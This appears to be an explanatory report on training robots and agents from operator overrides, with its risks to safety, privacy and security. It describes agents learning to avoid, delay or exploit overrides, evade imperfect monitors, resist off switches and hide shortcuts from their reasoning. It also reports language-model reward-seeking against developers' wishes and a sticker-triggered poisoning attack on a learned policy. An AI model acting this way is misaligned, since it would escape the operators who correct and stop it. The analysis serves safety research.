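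With software agents, even an attentive person may be too slow to stop a failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 60 of 695 cases, the failure was visible but the user had no meaningful chance to stop it. A compulsory pause before consequential actions, such as payments, would give the user that chance, though it wouldn't help much if the user approved everything without reading it.

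### Dangers that never come up

An operator can't correct the agent's behavior in a situation that doesn't occur during training. If a dog lies in front of the docking robot's charger once in 2,000 runs on average, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 supervised runs is about 2.5%, and in 1,000 runs it is still only 39%.

Operators can also keep dangerous situations out of the log by stepping in early. *Physical AI* gives the example of an operator who intervenes before a robot drops a cup. The log then contains the rescue but not what the policy would have done next. If operators always do this, the agent may never encounter the last moments before an accident, when it would most need to know what to do.

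One remedy is to let the agent fail where failure is harmless. Unsupervised crashes improved Zhu and colleagues' driving policy, but the crashes happened in a simulator. For *ROVE*, researchers instead filmed people acting out the robots' tasks, making 180 videos per task, half of them failures. A value network trained with these videos gave lower values to half-erased writing in a recorded whiteboard run that it hadn't trained on, while a network trained without them overrated it. This is a single example, and the videos trained only the value network, so they didn't directly show the robot what to do.

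Developers can also stage a danger, for example by putting a toy dog in front of the charger and having the operator take over. This reduces the gap for dangers that somebody has thought of, but not for others. When a danger is easy to foresee but risky to stage, a hand-written rule like the one for staircases is probably safer than relying on overrides.

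## Risks to safety, privacy and security

Overrides prevent harm only if the operator can take control when needed. Training an agent on overrides could make taking control harder. When overrides affect the agent's reward, it can gain by changing how often they happen, without necessarily doing the task better.

### Avoiding the operator, or leaning on them

RLIF, which penalises the step before each override and gives no other reward, is the simplest case. Suppose the hypothetical docking robot has a 20% chance of an override when it approaches its charger across the open floor. With a penalty of 1, that route has an expected reward of about −0.2. Behind the sofa the video often drops out, so the operator takes over only 2% of the time and the expected reward is −0.02. Training then favours the route behind the sofa even if the robot drives no better there. The robot can learn this without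 any concept of an operator, as long as it goes behind the sofa by chance a few times.

A robot trained on an operator's corrections could also learn to hide its errors. Operators tend to step in when progress stalls, so a robot trying to reach its charger might delay an override by moving in a way that looks purposeful without getting any closer.

The opposite problem is reliance on help. In the earlier example, standing straight had a value of −100, and standing askew had a value of −300 because the robot sometimes failed. If the operator rescues every askew approach without a penalty, standing askew is also worth about −100, and the robot has no incentive to line itself up. A penalty of 30 per rescue restores the incentive, because a rescued approach is then worth −130, which is worse than a straight approach but better than an askew one without help. With a penalty of 250, a rescued approach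 is worth −350, so training would favour avoiding the operator even though one askew approach in five fails. The penalty should therefore reflect the cost of the operator's time relative to the cost of a failure.

Even a well-chosen charge applies only when the operator notices the problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays if

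gain from breaking it > probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose the docking robot saves 50 steps, worth 50 in reward, by crossing a rug that the owner has put off limits. If the operator notices 90% of crossings and the penalty is 100, the expected penalty is 90, so the robot earns more by going around. If it learns to cross when the operator is busy with another robot, and detection falls to 40%, the expected penalty drops to 40 and the robot earns more by crossing. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, by making it better at evading the monitor. Improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

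This argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence on whether override-trained robots behave this way. The experiments with RLIF, HIL-SERL, Res-HIL and UniIntervene++ measured task success and how much help the robots needed, but did not test whether the robots had learned to avoid, delay or attract takeovers. A falling override rate doesn't show which happened, because it would fall whether the robot had improved at the task or learned to avoid takeovers. A developer could test for avoidance by offering the trained robot two equally good routes, one of them out of the operator's sight, and comparing its choices with those of a policy trained without a penalty for overrides.

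### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to stop an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), installing an off switch is easy, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off.

In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch more important boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, even though the boxes outside are still more important.

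Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of the task. In situation *s*, the agent follows

θ × *I*(*s*) × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ × *I*(*s*)) × (its own policy).

*I*(*s*) is the probability that the interruption is supposed to happen in that situation, and θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often it takes effect. The agent is *safely interruptible* if θ can rise towards 1 in such a way that the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for a world with no further interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any behaviour imposed during the interruption.

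Q-learning satisfies this definition under certain conditions, because its update uses the best known next action even when the agent is forced to take another. Ignoring discounting, its value for going outside is 1, since the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the agent actually took, so the shutdowns lower that value to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Sarsa can be fixed by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. An override log that stores the policy's proposed action at every step already contains the actions needed for this update.

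The conditions are demanding. There must be a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, with bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, while its random exploration gradually fades. An operator who always intervenes in the same place would prevent this, which is why θ has to start below 1. One schedule that works is

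θ = 1 − *c* / log *t*,

where *t* counts the steps and *c* is at most 1. θ applies after someone has pressed the button, so the agent sometimes ignores the button. With *c* = 1 and an operator who keeps the button pressed, the docking robot would still ignore it on about 7% of steps after a million steps, or 28 hours of driving. A smaller *c* reduces this at the cost of slower exploration. No one would want an emergency stop that worked this way.

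Real robots don't meet the other conditions either. A camera almost never takes the same image twice, and a robot that falls down the stairs can't get back to where it was. HIL-SERL builds on an off-policy method, which is mildly reassuring, but the proof doesn't cover HIL-SERL. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, which counts against the idea that a very capable agent must resist being stopped. They left open whether the same can be done for all methods that search directly for a good policy. Stein and Gonzalez's joystick system, which scored whole neural networks against the instructor, is roughly that kind of method.

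A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns interruptions the agent should learn nothing from, whereas an operator who straightens the docking robot is trying to teach it something. The theorem also assumes that the reward function is already correct. The two aims are partly compatible, because Q-learning can use the operator's turn to learn that turning right leads to the charger without learning to expect a rescue. But once a developer puts the override itself into the reward, as in RLIF, avoiding overrides becomes part of the task, and a method that learns this task perfectly will avoid them in whatever way works best.

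### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, in which the robot doesn't know exactly what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. Acting has a value *U* to the human, who knows *U* while the robot has only a guess, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

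Δ = average of [π(*U*) × *U*] − max(average of *U*, 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead.

Suppose the docking robot assigns a 60% chance to crossing the rug being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Crossing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because an owner who always decides correctly will allow only the good crossing. Δ is therefore 4, so the robot does better with its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot's estimate allows *U* to be either positive or negative.

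People make mistakes, though. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is more than crossing at once is worth only when *q* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that crossing is good, *q* has to be below 5%. In this example, the robot should defer only when the owner's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

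The main objection is that the result depends on the robot being uncertain when it should be. A robot that is 95% sure has the same incentive to ignore its owner whether it is right or wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, warning that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly treats the robot's belief about *U* as subjective, so nothing guarantees that it is accurate. The original model also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

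The result is a problem for override because, as *Q-OIL* found, operators' corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions. If the operator is right 60% of the time, the robot in the example does better by ignoring the switch once it is more than 60% sure that its own action is right. The game covers a single decision, so it can't be used to predict what would happen over a whole docking run. RLIF, HIL-SERL and RECAP also train the agent on rewards it has no reason to question, so they don't create the uncertainty that the argument depends on.

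### Related evidence from language models

The nearest experimental evidence comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what it believes its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse.

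The models then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks reward from its grader can behave just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. The two may act differently when the grader is absent or can no longer affect the outcome. An operator is such a grader whenever overrides carry a penalty, and override training is meant to let the agent work without the operator. Testing the agent only when it can detect that someone is watching would therefore miss the problem.

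A second result, about a model hiding shortcuts, comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

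Neither result transfers directly to a small network that steers a docking robot, which has no written reasoning and probably no concept of a grader. The Google run is still a useful warning, because the effect didn't depend on the model planning any deception. The training penalised a visible sign of the problem, and the sign became rarer while the problem grew. Operators also respond to visible signs when they override a robot, so training on their corrections could have the same effect.

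### Crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin, Texas, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence, at a speed ArenaEV gives as 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, a remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour.

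The third happened in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. This was the first crash that Tesla formally classed as remote operation in its report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Both known crash speeds are under the 10 miles per hour that Tesla gave Senator Markey as the upper limit for remote driving. Low speed reduces the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't give the operator a better view of the curb. Three crashes don't establish how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its operators drive. Operators also take over only when a car is already stuck, and driving in those situations is probably harder than ordinary driving.

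Crashes like these would make bad training data. The log would contain a car in difficulty, a human taking over and the human's actions, and RECAP would label those actions as positive regardless of the outcome. A company would need to remove such overrides from its training data or use a method that takes their outcomes into account.

Control can also change hands because the connection fails. At 20 centimetres a second, the docking robot travels 40 centimetres if it keeps carrying out the operator's last command during a two-second dropout, but only 6 centimetres if it stops after 0.3 seconds without a new command. Stopping is a good default for a small robot on a kitchen floor, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, so it needs a way to get off the road by itself. The system should make it obvious who is in control, since the operator and a person beside the robot may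 each believe that the other is responsible for stopping it.

### Privacy in the home

An operator who helps a home robot can see into the home. Owners of 1X's NEO can choose when to allow this by scheduling the sessions, but a visitor or a child who walks past the camera has not agreed to be seen. An operator who helps a browser agent may see private messages or a bank balance.

Recording adds a second risk, because the images are kept after the session ends. The 50 docking runs produce 30,000 camera images of someone's floor, furniture and family, and only 1,000 of them come from overrides. Keeping only the overrides would protect privacy much better, but developers have good reasons to keep the autonomous steps. A reasonable compromise might be to store full runs for a limited time, then delete the autonomous steps from rooms where the robot no longer has problems.

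Blurring faces is another option, but it can cause a training problem if the operator and the policy get different images. Suppose the operator sees a blurred shape while the policy receives a clear image of a sleeping dog. The operator may steer straight ahead, and the recording will pair the clear image of the dog with no attempt to avoid it. The developer should therefore blur both images the same way and check that the operator can still recognise anything the robot must not hit.

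If an owner withdraws consent, deleting the images doesn't undo the training that used them. Pathak and Krishna studied the same problem for operators.

### Insecure links and malicious teaching

An intruder who gained access to the override link could drive the robot. Orseau and Armstrong specify that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers intended, for example after it receives a digitally signed message. A signature shows that a command came from someone with the right key. It doesn't stop an operator from misusing a valid key, or an intruder from blocking the link, which could be as dangerous as taking control if the robot relies on help.

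In a system that learns from overrides, an intruder's commands can also be logged as trusted corrections, and the robot may repeat them long after the company has secured the link. Giving corrections extra weight makes this worse. Suppose three of the 25 docking overrides are malicious. Their 120 steps make up 0.4% of the log, but if half of every training batch comes from overrides, they make up 6% of the steps the policy trains on.

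A careful attacker would behave well most of the time, and might turn hard left only when the charger has a particular sticker. The policy could learn to turn left at the sticker and still pass a test of 300 runs, because none of the test chargers has one. Methods that estimate each operator's reliability would probably rate the attacker highly. Learning from rewards would help if the bad turn led to a recorded failure, but not against harm the reward didn't measure, such as pointing the camera into a bedroom.

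Developers can make such attacks harder by limiting how much any one operator contributes to a batch and by having a second person review overrides that differ from what other operators did in similar situations. They can also hold new corrections in a separate store until someone has checked them. This delays learning, but people would have little time to find a bad correction if the robot retrained within minutes of receiving it.

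### Who answers for a learned action

When a remote operator is driving, the record should make clear who was in control, but the wording of a report can obscure this. Tesla's description of the Houston crash, as quoted by Electrek, begins "While the ADS [automated driving system] was being supported remotely" and then describes the vehicle entering the slope. A reader could easily think the car was driving itself with some advice. The formal classification as remote operation is more informative. ArenaEV notes that the two Austin crashes became known only when Tesla removed the redactions from its older reports.

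Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent acts alone on something it learned from an operator. For example, the docking robot might knock over a lamp while making a turn it learned from a correction that an operator made six months earlier in a different room, perhaps one without a lamp. The developers chose to train on the correction, decided how much weight to give it, and approved the policy after testing. The owner may have moved the lamp. The log can identify the operators whose corrections went into the policy, but Pathak and Krishna's results suggest that it can't reliably show how much each of several operators contributed to one action.

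The company that trains and releases the agent should usually be responsible for its autonomous behaviour, since only the company can filter the corrections, test the result and withdraw the policy. US crash reporting and California's permit rules already put the main duties on companies. Operators who deliberately teach something harmful should still be held responsible. But holding operators liable for every later use of an honest correction would give them a strong reason not to intervene when a robot is in trouble.
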